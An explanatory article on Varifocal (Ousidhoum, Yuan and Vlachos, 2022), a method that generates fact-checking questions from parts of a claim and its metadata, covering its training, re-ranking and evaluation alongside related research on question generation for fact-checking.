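# Varifocal: generating questions for fact-checking (Ousidhoum, Yuan and Vlachos, 2022)

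## Why fact-checking can be treated as asking questions

Varifocal is a method that generates questions for fact-checking. It takes a short statement, such as a politician's remark about trade deficits, and produces several questions about different parts of it, which a person or a search engine can then try to answer. It does not look for evidence or decide whether the statement is true. Ousidhoum, Yuan and Vlachos (2022) presented the method in *Varifocal Question Generation for Fact-checking* at EMNLP, one of the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computer science that deals with human language).

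*Fact-checking as a conversation*, a talk Vlachos gave the same year, illustrates fact-checking with an example. The *claim*, the statement to be checked, is that the United Kingdom has ten times as many immigrants as Italy. The *evidence* is a small table of immigrant numbers, which gives 5.03 million for Italy and 5.64 million for the UK in 2016. The *verdict*, the label given to the claim after checking, is "false". The *justification* is the text that explains how the evidence leads to the verdict. In the talk, it is two sentences saying that no data support the claim. A fuller justification would divide the two numbers to show that the UK had about 1.1 times as many immigrants as Italy.

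Even this claim takes more than one lookup, because a checker needs the British and Italian figures and has to make sure both count the same kind of people in the same year. Vlachos used the claim again in the plan for AVeriTeC, a grant from the European Research Council (ERC) that paid for part of the work on Varifocal. The University of Cambridge's *Dr Andreas Vlachos wins an ERC Grant* compares the claim with an easier one, that the UK has 3.2 million EU immigrants, which a single fact from a database can settle. For harder claims, the project would generate several questions per claim, find answers in databases and text, and combine them into a verdict. The questions and answers would also serve as the justification for the verdict. CORDIS's *Automated Verification of Textual Claims*, the EU's public summary of the project, adds that the evidence can be useful even where the verdict is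 wrong.

The ERC grant supported Zhangdie Yuan and, in part, Andreas Vlachos, a professor at Cambridge. MONITIO, an EU project, also supported Vlachos and funded Nedjma Ousidhoum, then a postdoctoral researcher in his group and now a lecturer at Cardiff University. The project aimed to build a commercial platform that scans news in many languages, translates it and summarises it. The Portuguese company Priberam developed the platform, the Danish agency Scandinavian Communications planned its marketing, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle tested it in the field, and Cambridge handled verification. In *MONITIO*, Plaum and Patz describe a tool that checks a claim by generating related questions and then searching other sources. Patz and colleagues at Deutsche Welle also evaluated earlier versions of Varifocal.

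### How fact-checkers work

Ousidhoum and colleagues start from how people check facts. Drawing on a 2017 study by the journalism scholar Lucas Graves, they describe fact-checkers as answering questions about a claim, what was known at the time and local politics. This work is slow, with published estimates of the time needed to check a single claim ranging from 15 minutes to a full day.

For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in the summer of 2024. The fact-checkers worked in four steps: choosing a claim, searching for evidence, reaching a verdict and writing it up. The search was central, and they wanted primary sources, meaning court documents, official statements or the person who seemed to have started the story. One Polish fact-checker said he would get migration statistics from migration officials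 and avoid citing a news report that cites somebody else.

Most of the fact-checkers did not want software to give them a verdict. They thought the task was too complex for a machine, and a confidence score alone raised more doubts than it settled. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. They wanted to see which sources a tool had checked, which search terms it had used, why a document counted as relevant, and what information was missing. They apply the same standard to their own articles, which should let a reader repeat the check step by step.

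A list of questions with answers and sources comes fairly close to this, because it records what somebody looked for and shows where they found no answer. Warren and colleagues did not test that format on their interviewees, though, and ten interviews, all in English, are weak evidence of how the profession would receive it. The fact-checkers also said that published explanations are much tidier than the research behind them, which one called chaotic. Reconstructing the questions from a finished article will therefore probably recover the tidy version of the research.

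The question form may also help readers. Ousidhoum and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sacha Altay and others, which found that information about COVID-19 improved attitudes towards vaccination more when people received it as answers to questions than when they received only the facts. This finding concerns how to convey a fact-check. The main evidence on whether questions help somebody carry one out comes from an experiment two years before Varifocal.

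### The QABriefs study

In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), Fan, Piktus and colleagues, including Vlachos, asked whether people check claims better after reading a short brief. They tried three kinds. A passage brief contained a relevant passage from Wikipedia, an entity brief contained the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia page for each person or thing in the claim, and a QABrief contained questions and their answers.

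One of their claims is that Social Security, the US pension system, "was basically invented" at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and that Franklin Roosevelt got the idea there. The entity brief identifies Roosevelt as the 32nd president, which is true but doesn't help much in checking the claim. The QABrief's three questions are what Social Security is, when Roosevelt implemented it, and who invented it. The answer to the third question is that political scientists at Madison developed the 1934 proposal for a federal pension plan.

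No collection of such briefs existed, so Fan and colleagues had one made on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each crowdworker read a claim and a professional's fact-checking article about it, then wrote at least three questions to reconstruct the professional's steps. Each question had to make sense by itself, unlike "why did he do that", and could not be a yes/no question or a rewording of the claim. Other crowdworkers removed poor questions and edited unclear ones, for instance by adding a year to a question about a statistic.

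The answers came from a separate round of work. Crowdworkers searched the web through a search bar that blocked fact-checking sites. They could paste up to 250 words from a page, write the answer themselves if it sat in a graph or an image, or explain why they could find none. In that last case a second group tried again. The finished QABriefs dataset holds 6,897 claims and 21,168 questions, about three per claim. (Ousidhoum and colleagues, who reused it, count 7,535 claims for the same number of questions.)

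Fan and colleagues collected questions from more than one person for each of 50 claims. About half of the questions were close enough to count as paraphrases. People evidently agree to a fair degree on what to ask, but there is no single correct list, so it is awkward to grade a machine's questions against one person's.

The answers also don't always settle whether a claim is true. Another claim in the dataset is that the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has an overturned record close to 80%. One answer in its brief gives a median reversal rate of around 70 percent for all federal circuits, and another gives 2.50 reversals per thousand decisions for the Ninth. These rates must be measured against different totals. The brief reveals this problem, but the reader still has to work out which measure the claim is about.

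Fan and colleagues used this data to train QABriefer, a model that writes questions from a claim, takes the top search result for each and produces an answer. To test the briefs, they asked crowdworkers to judge 500 claims as true, false or in the middle, and to write at least 20 words defending each decision. Some had only a search bar, while others also had a brief. The researchers ran this test three times to see how much the results varied. A smaller test, with 100 claims and volunteer graduate students, compared the search bar alone with QABriefs from the model and from human writers. In both tests, accuracy meant agreement with the professionals' verdict.

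QABriefs raised the crowdworkers' accuracy by 10% over the search bar alone, and briefs in general cut their average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. The volunteers' accuracy rose by 4%, and they worked about 20% faster. They were more accurate to begin with and spent about twice as long on a claim as the crowdworkers, which probably left less room for improvement.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the questions. Passage briefs did no better than the search bar, so a page of related text is not enough. But entity briefs, which contain no questions, helped the crowdworkers somewhat. Human-written QABriefs gave the best results in both groups, but their writers had read the professional's article first, and some of the advantage over the model's briefs may have come from knowing how the check turned out. Reading the article first also made some of their questions faulty, which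 matters for how Varifocal scored. The model's briefs are the fairer test, since someone checking a new claim has no such article to read.

Fan and colleagues don't claim that briefs would change the work of professional fact-checkers, who work under different conditions, often have years of experience and pursue alternative readings of a claim. They also found that around 45% of the crowdworkers who received a human-written QABrief never used the search bar, even though accuracy was lower without it. A brief can make people overconfident, and they could easily miss an error in it.

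Ousidhoum and colleagues are less cautious, citing the 20% saving in time as a reason to generate questions and calling the task useful for assisting professionals. That figure comes from graduate students working through 100 claims. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much time professional fact-checkers would save.

### Why earlier question generators did not fit

Many systems could already write questions in 2022. Most did *answer-aware question generation*, in which a model receives a passage and an answer from it, then writes a question that fits the answer. These models are usually trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. This works well for reading tests, where the passage and answer are already available, but a fact-checker has neither and is still trying to find the passage that contains the answer.

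If the claim itself is used as the passage, an answer-aware model can generate questions about what the claim states, but not about what it leaves out. An example in Vlachos's talk is the claim that Crimea was part of Russia until 1954, when it passed to Soviet Ukraine. Vlachos asks two questions about it: "When was Crimea part of Russia?" and "When did Crimea become part of Ukraine?" A model given "1954" as the answer might well generate the second question too, and the question would be the same whether or not the date is right. But the model couldn't generate a question about who decided on the transfer, because the claim contains no answer to give it. Fact-checks often depend on missing information of this kind.

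Vlachos also says in the talk that questions about different parts of a claim are better at retrieving evidence that refutes it. The slides include no experiment supporting this, but the reasoning is plausible. A search for the whole claim tends to favour pages that repeat it, whereas a question about when Crimea changed hands matches a page with a different date just as well as one with the claimed date.

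There were a few ways to generate questions without a given answer, but none was satisfactory for fact-checking. Some researchers had built systems that ask for missing details in product descriptions. If most laptop listings mention some property and one does not, the system can ask about it. Claims are too varied for that kind of comparison. A 2021 system by Jing Yang and others generated questions for fact-checking, but it assumed that the evidence was already available. QABriefer came closest because it needed only the claim, or the claim and its source. Its developers had tested whole briefs on people but had scored the generated questions only with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many word sequences a text shares with a reference. Varifocal keeps the general design of an answer-aware model but replaces the answer with a *focal point*, which is a part of the claim or a detail such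 as its date.

### Whom the questions should serve

Ousidhoum and Vlachos returned to the question of users a year later. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) reviewed 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and recorded who was supposed to use each system, how, and for what purpose. They judged that 56% of the papers were vague about these uses. Among the papers that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers outright, 81% used classification, in which a model assigns a label, and only 31% included any search for evidence. By contrast, fact-checkers say that most of their effort goes into finding evidence and explaining it.

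They advise naming the users and looking beyond professional journalists, who made up 62% of the users named in papers, to ordinary media consumers, citizen journalists and social media moderators. Vlachos had already proposed automated fact-checking as a tool for ordinary citizens in a 2014 paper with Sebastian Riedel. They praise the QABriefs study in particular for testing its intended use on people. By that standard, the experiment is more direct evidence for helping members of the public than for helping newsrooms.

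The field has moved partly in their direction. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) built a system to automate this kind of analysis and ran it on newer fact-checking papers. Compared with earlier papers, more of these aimed to support human fact-checkers and fewer proposed full automation, but vague statements of purpose had also become more common.

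Schlichtkrull and colleagues also warn that providing evidence doesn't necessarily make a tool safe. If a system presents one source as the most relevant, users may accept that ranking even if they would have chosen a different source themselves. If it presents many documents, users may be swayed by the number, even when all of them go back to one origin. Questions carry the same risk, because whoever chooses them also chooses what the reader will look into. The crowdworkers who never opened the search bar saw only what had been chosen for them.

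## How a part of a claim becomes a question

A focal point is either a continuous stretch of words from the claim or an item of its *metadata*, meaning facts about the claim that are not in its wording. Varifocal uses two kinds of metadata, the claim's date and its source, such as a speaker or a website. It generates one question from each focal point combined with the full claim, then keeps the best questions.

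The focal point helps determine the question but is not its answer. For example, Varifocal generated "What is the trade deficit with China?" from the focal point "trade" in Donald Trump's claim that the US has trade deficits with almost every country. Neither "trade" nor the rest of the claim answers this question. *AnswerQuest* (2021), a system that generates questions and answers from documents, extracts similar pieces of text, including names, noun phrases and parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. But it uses each piece as an answer, as answer-aware models do.

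Ousidhoum and colleagues compare focal points to prompts, the short texts that people add to a language model's input to steer its output. A classification system typically has a few fixed prompts, such as one for each label. Focal points come from the claim, so they differ between claims, and a more complex claim has more of them.

A focal point can be an ordinary word or phrase as well as a named entity (a person, place, organisation or similar). Developers of question generators often build their questions around named entities, and Ousidhoum and colleagues cite *PAQ* (2021), a collection of 65 million generated questions, as an example.

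### Extracting the focal points

The main example in the Varifocal paper is the claim that police arrested Miss Universe Guyana 2017 at London Heathrow with 2 kilograms of cocaine. The story seems to have been fake, since the rating guidelines include a question about why anyone would make it up.

Varifocal first runs the claim through a dependency parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on, forming a tree. In "with 2 kilograms of cocaine", the word "kilograms" depends on "with", while "2" and "of" depend on "kilograms", and "cocaine" depends on "of". A *subtree* is a word and everything below it in the tree. The subtree of "kilograms" is "2 kilograms of cocaine", and the subtree of "airport" is "London Heathrow airport". Every subtree becomes a focal point, from single words up to the whole claim. This gives more coherent phrases than cutting the sentence at random,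 which could produce "airport with 2".

Varifocal+Meta, the version with metadata, uses a sentence template to add the source and date. For this claim, it puts "statenews.com reported on 11/15/17 that" in front of the original sentence.

The focal point "Miss Universe Guyana 2017" led to a question about who she is. Another question was "Where was Miss Universe Guyana arrested in 2017?", and Ousidhoum and colleagues attribute the question's precision to the date in the metadata. This is a weak example of the metadata's effect, because the year is also in her title. The question also presupposes the arrest, so it has no correct answer if the story is fake.

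Later researchers have tried to avoid such assumptions. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) splits the claim that San Jose is the biggest city in Texas into two questions: whether San Jose is in Texas and, if so, whether it is the biggest city there. In a test on claims that people had already divided into smaller ones, a language model judged that questions of this kind covered about 89% of the smaller claims. Varifocal does not check what its questions assume.

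Claims in QABriefs had 22 focal points on average, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 169. Adding metadata raised all three figures by six, to 28, 10 and 175. The metadata consists of only two items, so the rest of the increase presumably comes from the words of the template. Each word or punctuation mark heads exactly one subtree, so a claim can't have more focal points than it has words and punctuation marks. An average of 22 fits an ordinary sentence, but the claim with 169 must be closer in length to a long paragraph.

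### Generating the question

The generator takes a claim *c* and a focal point *f* and produces a question *q* one word at a time. The probability of the whole question is

$$p(q \mid c, f) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(q_k \mid q_1, \ldots, q_{k-1}, [c; f])$$

Here *n* is the number of words in the question, *q*ₖ is the word at position *k*, and [*c*; *f*] is the model's numerical representation of the claim joined to the focal point. The probability of each word depends on this representation and on the words before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the question. All questions about a claim share the same *c*, so the differences between them come from the focal point.

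The generator is BART, a language model that Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained to reconstruct text from corrupted versions. They found it particularly effective at generating text after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). Ousidhoum and colleagues fine-tuned it first on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and then on 5,228 claims and 14,371 questions from QABriefs. They set aside 999 claims for training the re-ranker, which later scores the questions, and 653 each for validation and testing. The trained version with metadata is public on Hugging Face as *varifocal_qg_fact-checking*.

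### Training with answers in place of focal points

The generator needs training examples that pair focal points with the questions they should lead to. QABriefs has claims, questions and answers, but it does not record which part of a claim prompted each question. Ousidhoum and colleagues therefore assumed that each question belongs to the focal point that most resembles its answer.

*Varifocal* measures resemblance with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is higher when they point in more similar directions, with a maximum of 1. Comparing embeddings is much faster than feeding every pair of texts through a large model. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) cut the time needed to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours to 5 seconds.

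The matching is *greedy*, meaning each answer is paired with the most similar focal point still available, even if a later answer would match that focal point better. For example, one QABriefs claim says that the Ninth Circuit has an overturned record close to 80%. Its four questions ask what the Ninth Circuit is, what a court overturn is, what the average overturn rate is for a US circuit, and what percentage of Ninth Circuit rulings are overturned. The table compares their answers with four of the claim's focal points, using similarity values invented for illustration.

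| Focal point | Answer 1: a list of courts in Alaska, Arizona and California | Answer 2: to disagree with a lower court's decision | Answer 3: a median of around 70 percent for all circuits | Answer 4: 2.50 reversals per thousand cases in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Ninth Circuit" | **0.46** | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| "overturned" | 0.10 | **0.41** | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| "close to 80%" | 0.05 | 0.06 | **0.52** | 0.20 |
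| "an overturned record close to 80%" | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.45 | **0.48** |

Going through the answers from left to right, the method sensibly pairs the list of courts with "The Ninth Circuit" and the definition with "overturned". It then pairs the median for all circuits with "close to 80%", because both are percentages. This trains the generator to respond to the claimed figure with a question about other courts. The Ninth Circuit's own rate is most similar to "The Ninth Circuit", but that focal point has already been used, so the method pairs the rate with "an overturned record close to 80%", which is a good match, though partly by luck.

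The order in which questions are matched with phrases also matters. If the pair with the highest similarity in the table were matched first, the question about the Ninth Circuit's own rate would be matched with "The Ninth Circuit", at 0.62. The question about the list of courts would then be matched with "an overturned record close to 80%", and the generator would learn to generate a question about what the Ninth Circuit is from a phrase about its record. Ousidhoum and colleagues don't specify the order they used.

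Some poor matches are hard to avoid with this method. A checker might well want a comparison with the average for other circuits, but no part of the claim mentions that average, so the question about it has no natural focal point. When a claim is false, the correct answer may also look less like the part of the claim it contradicts. Fan and colleagues report that answers in QABriefs average about 43 words, compared with four in SQuAD. A two-word focal point is a fair substitute for a SQuAD answer but a much worse one for a paragraph copied from a web page. Answers that only explain why the crowdworker found nothing may not resemble any part of the claim.

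An obvious alternative is to match focal points to the questions themselves, since "What is the Ninth Circuit?" shares most of its words with the right focal point. Ousidhoum and colleagues don't compare the two approaches.

The training claims also have fewer than three questions each on average, so greedy matching uses only about three of a typical claim's 22 focal points. For a new claim, the trained system generates questions from all the claim's focal points, including many of a kind that was rare in training. Some of these questions are bound to be poor, so the quality of the output depends heavily on the step that sorts them.

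### Choosing among the questions

Varifocal first removes near-duplicates, using a threshold of 0.8 on BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences. It then scores the remaining questions with a re-ranker based on BERT, an earlier language model suited to analysing text. The re-ranker predicts how similar a question is to the closest gold question, meaning one written by a human annotator for the same claim. Its training minimises the average squared error:

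$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2, \qquad y_i = \max_{q^* \in Q} \mathrm{sim}(q_i, q^*)$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of generated questions in the training data, *Q* is the set of gold questions for the claim, and sim is the cosine similarity of the Sentence-BERT embeddings. The target *y*ᵢ is the similarity between a generated question and its closest gold question, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the re-ranker's prediction. Suppose a question about the Ninth Circuit has similarities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 to the four gold questions. Its target is 0.9, so a prediction of 0.7 gives a squared error of 0.04. A new claim has no gold questions, so Varifocal ranks the candidates by predicted score alone.

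Ousidhoum and colleagues' formula for *ŷ*ᵢ gives the re-ranker only the question as input. If the system works this way, the re-ranker can learn what good questions tend to look like, but it can't score how well a question suits the claim.

It also scores each question separately. Two questions with the same meaning but different wording can both pass the BLEU filter, and if they resemble the same gold question, both will score highly. The top questions could therefore all be about one part of the claim, even though Varifocal uses many focal points in order to cover different parts. Ousidhoum and colleagues recognise that a set of questions needs variety in meaning as well as in wording, and leave the evaluation of whole sets to future work.

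Varifocal's target rests on the assumption that a question is better the closer it is to what a person wrote. Setty and Setty (2024), in *QuestGen*, give some reason to doubt this. They used questions from people and from six models to search for evidence on 100 claims, then had another model predict whether each claim was true. Human-written questions led to a macro F1 score of 0.55, where macro F1 averages performance on true and false claims and 1 is perfect. Questions from five of the six models did better, with the best reaching 0.63. Setty and Setty suggest that people may concentrate on subtle points and leave other parts of the claim uncovered. Their test was small and used human questions from a different dataset, so it doesn't show that Varifocal's target is wrong, but it does suggest that resemblance to human questions is a poor substitute for testing whether a question helps to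 find evidence.

### Which focal points work best

Ousidhoum and colleagues compared questions generated from focal points that are named entities with questions generated from all other focal points. The non-entity questions scored slightly higher on BLEU-4, which counts sequences of up to four words shared with the gold questions (16.13 against 15.44). They also scored higher on two other measures of overlap, ROUGE-2 (18.33 against 17.48) and METEOR (36.88 against 35.15). The paper's column headings for these two measures appear to be swapped, because the values under each are close to the other's values in the main results, so the scores here are given with the headings corrected. The differences are small, but they suggest that a system using only named entities would miss some useful questions.

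Human ratings of *informativeness*, or how much a question's answer would help decide whether the claim is true, also varied with the grammatical role of the focal point. On a scale from 0 to 3, questions based on prepositional phrases averaged 2.63, direct objects 2.58, objects of prepositions 2.49 and nouns that modify other nouns, like "trade" in "trade deficits", 2.37. Questions based on subjects averaged 2.18, below the overall average of 2.33, although Ousidhoum and colleagues list subjects among the roles that seem to lead to the best questions.

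One of the prepositional phrases was "of our country", from Trump's claim that black home ownership was at its highest level in the country's history. It led to the question "What is the highest black home ownership in the history of the US?" Prepositional phrases often set the place or scope of a claim, which may be why they make useful focal points. But the raters saw only two questions from this version of Varifocal for each of 25 claims. Those 50 questions covered at least five roles, so there were at most ten per role on average, too few to rank the roles.

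### The cost of too many questions

Varifocal generates an average of 22 questions to find the few that a fact-checker might use. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that this produces many duplicates and increases the running time. They propose extracting only the types of focal point most likely to lead to good questions. The comparison with named entities gives this proposal some support, since leaving out some of the focal points did not lower the scores.

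Extra questions can also make a check less accurate if they are used to search for evidence. In *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025) built a system that breaks a claim into parts, searches for evidence and gives a verdict. They tested it with one to five questions per claim. For claims that require combining two pieces of evidence, macro F1 rose from 0.47 with one question to 0.60 with three, then fell to 0.54 with five. They attribute the fall to redundant or noisy searches. More complex claims continued to benefit from four or five questions. The samples were small, at 100 claims per dataset, but one number of questions is unlikely to suit every claim.

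Most question generators for fact-checking now prompt a large language model, according to the survey *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024). *Think Right, Not More* (2025), for example, prompts the model to cover all relevant aspects of a claim without overlap between questions. This avoids generating a question for every phrase, but a model may still produce more questions than necessary. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a model allowed up to five search questions produced exactly five in 98.6% of cases on one dataset, although about two thirds of the dataset's questions needed only two facts. That study was about general question answering, and the extra searches were meant to catch more evidence.

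Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, instead trained a model with rewards for asking useful questions. One reward penalises questions with similar embeddings. Another depends on whether the verdict changes when a question and its answer are removed, and is highest when the verdict is right with the question but wrong without it. On two datasets unlike the training data, average accuracy fell from 69.8% to 65.0% without the second reward, and to 66.6% without the similarity penalty. On data similar to the training data, leaving out either one changed accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. Checking a question's effect on the verdict tests its usefulness more directly than comparing it with a gold question, but requires evidence and a verdict during training, neither of which Varifocal's re-ranker uses.

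## What makes a good fact-checking question, and how Varifocal scored

Ousidhoum and colleagues asked people to rate Varifocal's questions and measured how closely those questions matched the gold questions. They did not use the questions to search for evidence, so the results depend heavily on their definition of a good question.

### The four criteria

The raters scored each question 0 or 1 on intelligibility, clarity and relevance, and 0 to 3 on informativeness.

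A question is intelligible if a person can understand it without seeing the claim, even if the grammar is imperfect. "How many less do Florida's teachers pay?" is not intelligible. A question is clear if it is precise enough for someone to answer confidently with a search engine. "What policies violate federal law?" is too broad. The claim may supply missing details, so a question about "the southern border" can be clear without naming the country. A person who has read the claim would know which country is meant, but a search engine given only the question would lack that information.

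A question is relevant, in a narrower sense than usual, if it mentions entities related to the claim, which can come from the claim's wording or metadata. Informativeness is scored from 0 to 3, where 0 means useless, 1 means unlikely to help, 2 means possibly helpful and 3 means crucial to the check. An informative question must also be intelligible, clear and relevant, so an irrelevant question should lose marks on informativeness too.

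One of the test claims came from Marco Rubio, who said in November 2018 that the elections department in Broward, Florida, had a history of violating the law. All four questions below scored 1 for intelligibility and clarity. BART here means Ousidhoum and colleagues' replication of the earlier system QABriefer, which used the same language model as Varifocal.

| Question | Written by | Relevance | Informativeness |
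|---|---|---|---|
| "Did the Broward elections department violate the law?" | Varifocal with metadata | 1 | 3 |
| "When did the Broward elections department violate the law?" | Varifocal with metadata | 1 | 2 |
| "How will Rubio oversee that the election is done correctly?" | Human (gold) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "What is the history of violating the law?" | BART | 0 | 0 |

BART's question leaves out the department. The gold question is about overseeing an election, which the claim does not mention. The top-rated question is easy to understand and obviously matters, but it nearly repeats the claim. Under the guidelines, a question should not directly ask whether the claim is true, although a yes/no question is acceptable if the verdict depends on it. The raters seem to have applied this rule unevenly. They gave only 1.33 to a gold question that asked "how true" it was that black home ownership was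 at a record high.

The human writers had little chance to earn full marks this way, because Fan and colleagues had discouraged them from asking yes/no questions or rewording the claim.

### Overlap with the gold questions

For the automatic evaluation, Ousidhoum and colleagues compared five systems on 653 test claims. The SQuAD-only system used focal points but had no training on fact-checking questions. For wh-BART, they forced BART to begin its questions with common question words such as "what" and "how". The table shows four of their eight measures. TER counts the edits needed to turn a generated question into the gold question, so lower is better.

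| System | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-1 | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 11.83 | 31.57 | 33.66 | 0.804 |
| wh-BART | 10.54 | 33.62 | 29.97 | 0.870 |
| SQuAD-only | 11.95 | 30.67 | 32.70 | 0.809 |
| Varifocal | 15.17 | 34.84 | 37.27 | **0.755** |
| Varifocal with metadata | **15.54** | **37.02** | **38.19** | 0.764 |

Both versions of Varifocal beat the other systems on all eight measures. Ousidhoum and colleagues write that SQuAD-only slightly outperformed BART, which they take as a sign that focal points are useful. SQuAD-only did better than BART on BLEU-2, BLEU-4 and a measure based on sequences of characters, but worse on the other five.

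It is hard to tell how much of Varifocal's lead comes from focal points, because there was no version of Varifocal that lacked only those. Varifocal also had extra training on SQuAD and a re-ranker that favours questions likely to resemble gold ones, and BART apparently had neither. The comparison with wh-BART shows that choosing a question word is not enough to close the gap. SQuAD-only is a closer match to Varifocal, since it has focal points and a re-ranker. Its BLEU-4 score was 3.2 points lower, which suggests that training on fact-checking questions accounts for much of the improvement.

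The BART baseline may also have been slightly weak, because it seems to follow the simplest of the three versions of QABriefer that Fan and colleagues tried. That version was given only the claim and scored 12.8 BLEU, while a version that was also given the source and generated questions one at a time scored 13.4. This difference of 0.6 is small compared with Varifocal's lead of more than 3 points.

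A larger problem is that word overlap doesn't reliably show whether a question is useful. For the claim about black home ownership, the raters gave full marks to "What is the highest black home ownership in the history of the US?", even though it shares no two consecutive words with the gold question, "How true is it that black ownership is at its highest level ever?" Conversely, a question about the wrong court or year could score well if it matched a gold question in every other word.

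Setty and Setty later found a similar pattern. On a dataset of yes/no questions, a fine-tuned BART model scored 0.64 on BLEU (on a scale from 0 to 1), while Mistral, a larger model that they prompted without fine-tuning, scored 0.54. But when two people rated the usefulness of questions for 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 5, Mistral scored 4.17 and BART 2.81.

### The human ratings

Ousidhoum and colleagues recruited three volunteers, all NLP researchers who had not worked on the paper. The volunteers rated 250 questions, ten for each of 25 claims: two gold questions and two from each of four systems. Each source therefore supplied 50 questions. The raters did not know which system had produced a question or the question's rank.

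| Source | Intelligibility | Clarity | Relevance | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | **0.97** | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.72 |
| BART | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.49 |
| SQuAD-only | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 1.91 |
| Varifocal | **0.97** | **0.94** | **0.93** | **2.33** |
| Varifocal with metadata | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 2.10 |

Varifocal did best or tied for best on every criterion, and raters found its questions more relevant and informative than the human ones. The systems differed most in how many of their questions received a 3.

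The raters often disagreed about informativeness, however. Ousidhoum and colleagues measured agreement with *free-marginal kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected from random scoring:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the proportion of cases in which two raters gave the same score, and *k* is the number of possible scores. Agreement was highest on intelligibility, with a kappa of 0.88, followed by clarity (0.74) and relevance (0.58). On informativeness it was only 0.32. With four possible scores, a kappa of 0.32 means that two raters agreed on informativeness about 49% of the time, compared with 25% if they had scored at random. The formula treats scores of 2 and 3 as the same level of disagreement as scores of 0 and 3, so the raters may have been closer than kappa suggests.

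Since the raters did not know where the questions came from, their disagreements probably added noise without favouring any one system. If scores for individual questions typically differ from their average by about one point, the difference between two averages of 50 questions will vary by roughly 0.2 through chance. Varifocal's lead of 0.61 over the gold questions is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be pure luck, although some questions are about the same claim and so are not fully independent.

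The effect of metadata is less certain. Adding the date and source improved seven of the eight automatic scores but lowered all four human averages, with informativeness falling by 0.23. This could easily be chance, or the metadata may help the system imitate gold questions, some of which had a year added for clarity, while also prompting less useful questions. For example, the question about when the Broward department broke the law, which was generated using the date as a focal point, assumes that the department did break the law.

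### Why the human questions scored lower

Ousidhoum and colleagues attribute the low relevance of some gold questions to the fact that crowdworkers wrote them after reading a professional's fact-checking article. Some assumed that the claim was true or false, or mentioned people and events that appear only in the article. One irrelevant question in the rating guidelines, about the Miss Universe Guyana claim, asks why someone would invent a story about her hiding cocaine in coffee bags. The claim doesn't mention coffee bags, and the question assumes that the story is false.

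*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) calls this fault *context dependence* and credits Ousidhoum and colleagues with finding it in QABriefs. It affects claims as well as questions. Nobody can check "unemployment is rising" without knowing the country and period, so the dataset's annotators added such details to the claims.

Context dependence also makes the automatic scores harder to interpret. Rubio's claim alone gives no basis for asking how he will oversee an election, so a system given only the claim loses points for not generating a question it could not have predicted.

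But the gold questions may also have scored poorly because of how the study defined relevance. Varifocal builds every question around part of the claim or its metadata, so its questions are likely to mention the right entities. A person who knows the subject may ask about something else. For example, a strict rater could call the question about the average overturn rate irrelevant because it does not mention the Ninth Circuit, and would then have to mark it down for informativeness too.

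The SQuAD-only results fit this explanation. That system was not trained on fact-checking questions and often produced awkward ones, yet it scored at least as well as the gold questions on informativeness. Working from the claim is not enough by itself, though, since BART also did this and came last.

The study also compared Varifocal's two highest-ranked questions, picked from many candidates, with two questions from a small human-written set. The human writers meant their questions to work together. "What is the Ninth Circuit?", for example, is useful background for a reader who doesn't know, but it looks weak when rated alone. The results therefore show that Varifocal can generate clear questions that seem useful to someone who has seen only the claim. They are much weaker evidence that Varifocal is better than people at working out what to investigate, because the raters were not fact-checkers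 and only predicted how useful the answers would be.

### Testing Varifocal on product descriptions

Ousidhoum and colleagues also trained Varifocal to ask about details missing from Amazon product descriptions. They tested it against a 2021 system by Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and others, which relies on comparisons with similar products. Varifocal scored 13.2 on BLEU-4, slightly above a simple baseline from the 2021 study (12.89) but well below that study's best model (18.55).

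Majumder and colleagues' model was also given other questions that customers had asked and had to predict the missing one, whereas Varifocal generated all its questions from the description alone. Ousidhoum and colleagues describe the result as competitive, which seems generous given a gap of more than 5 points. The result does show that focal points can be used outside fact-checking without redesigning the method. It also shows that it helps to know what similar texts usually contain, and focal points cannot provide that knowledge.

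### Questions that go beyond the claim

This limits fact-checking too. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that the claim and its metadata may not be enough to generate all the necessary questions, and suggest using knowledge bases and search engines.

Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) studied the problem directly in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, presented at the same conference. Trained annotators read political claims, each with a paragraph from its professional fact-check, and broke each claim into yes/no questions. These include *literal* questions about what the claim states and *implied* questions about what it leaves unsaid, such as political context that would change how a reader sees it. The resulting dataset, ClaimDecomp, contains more than 1,000 claims.

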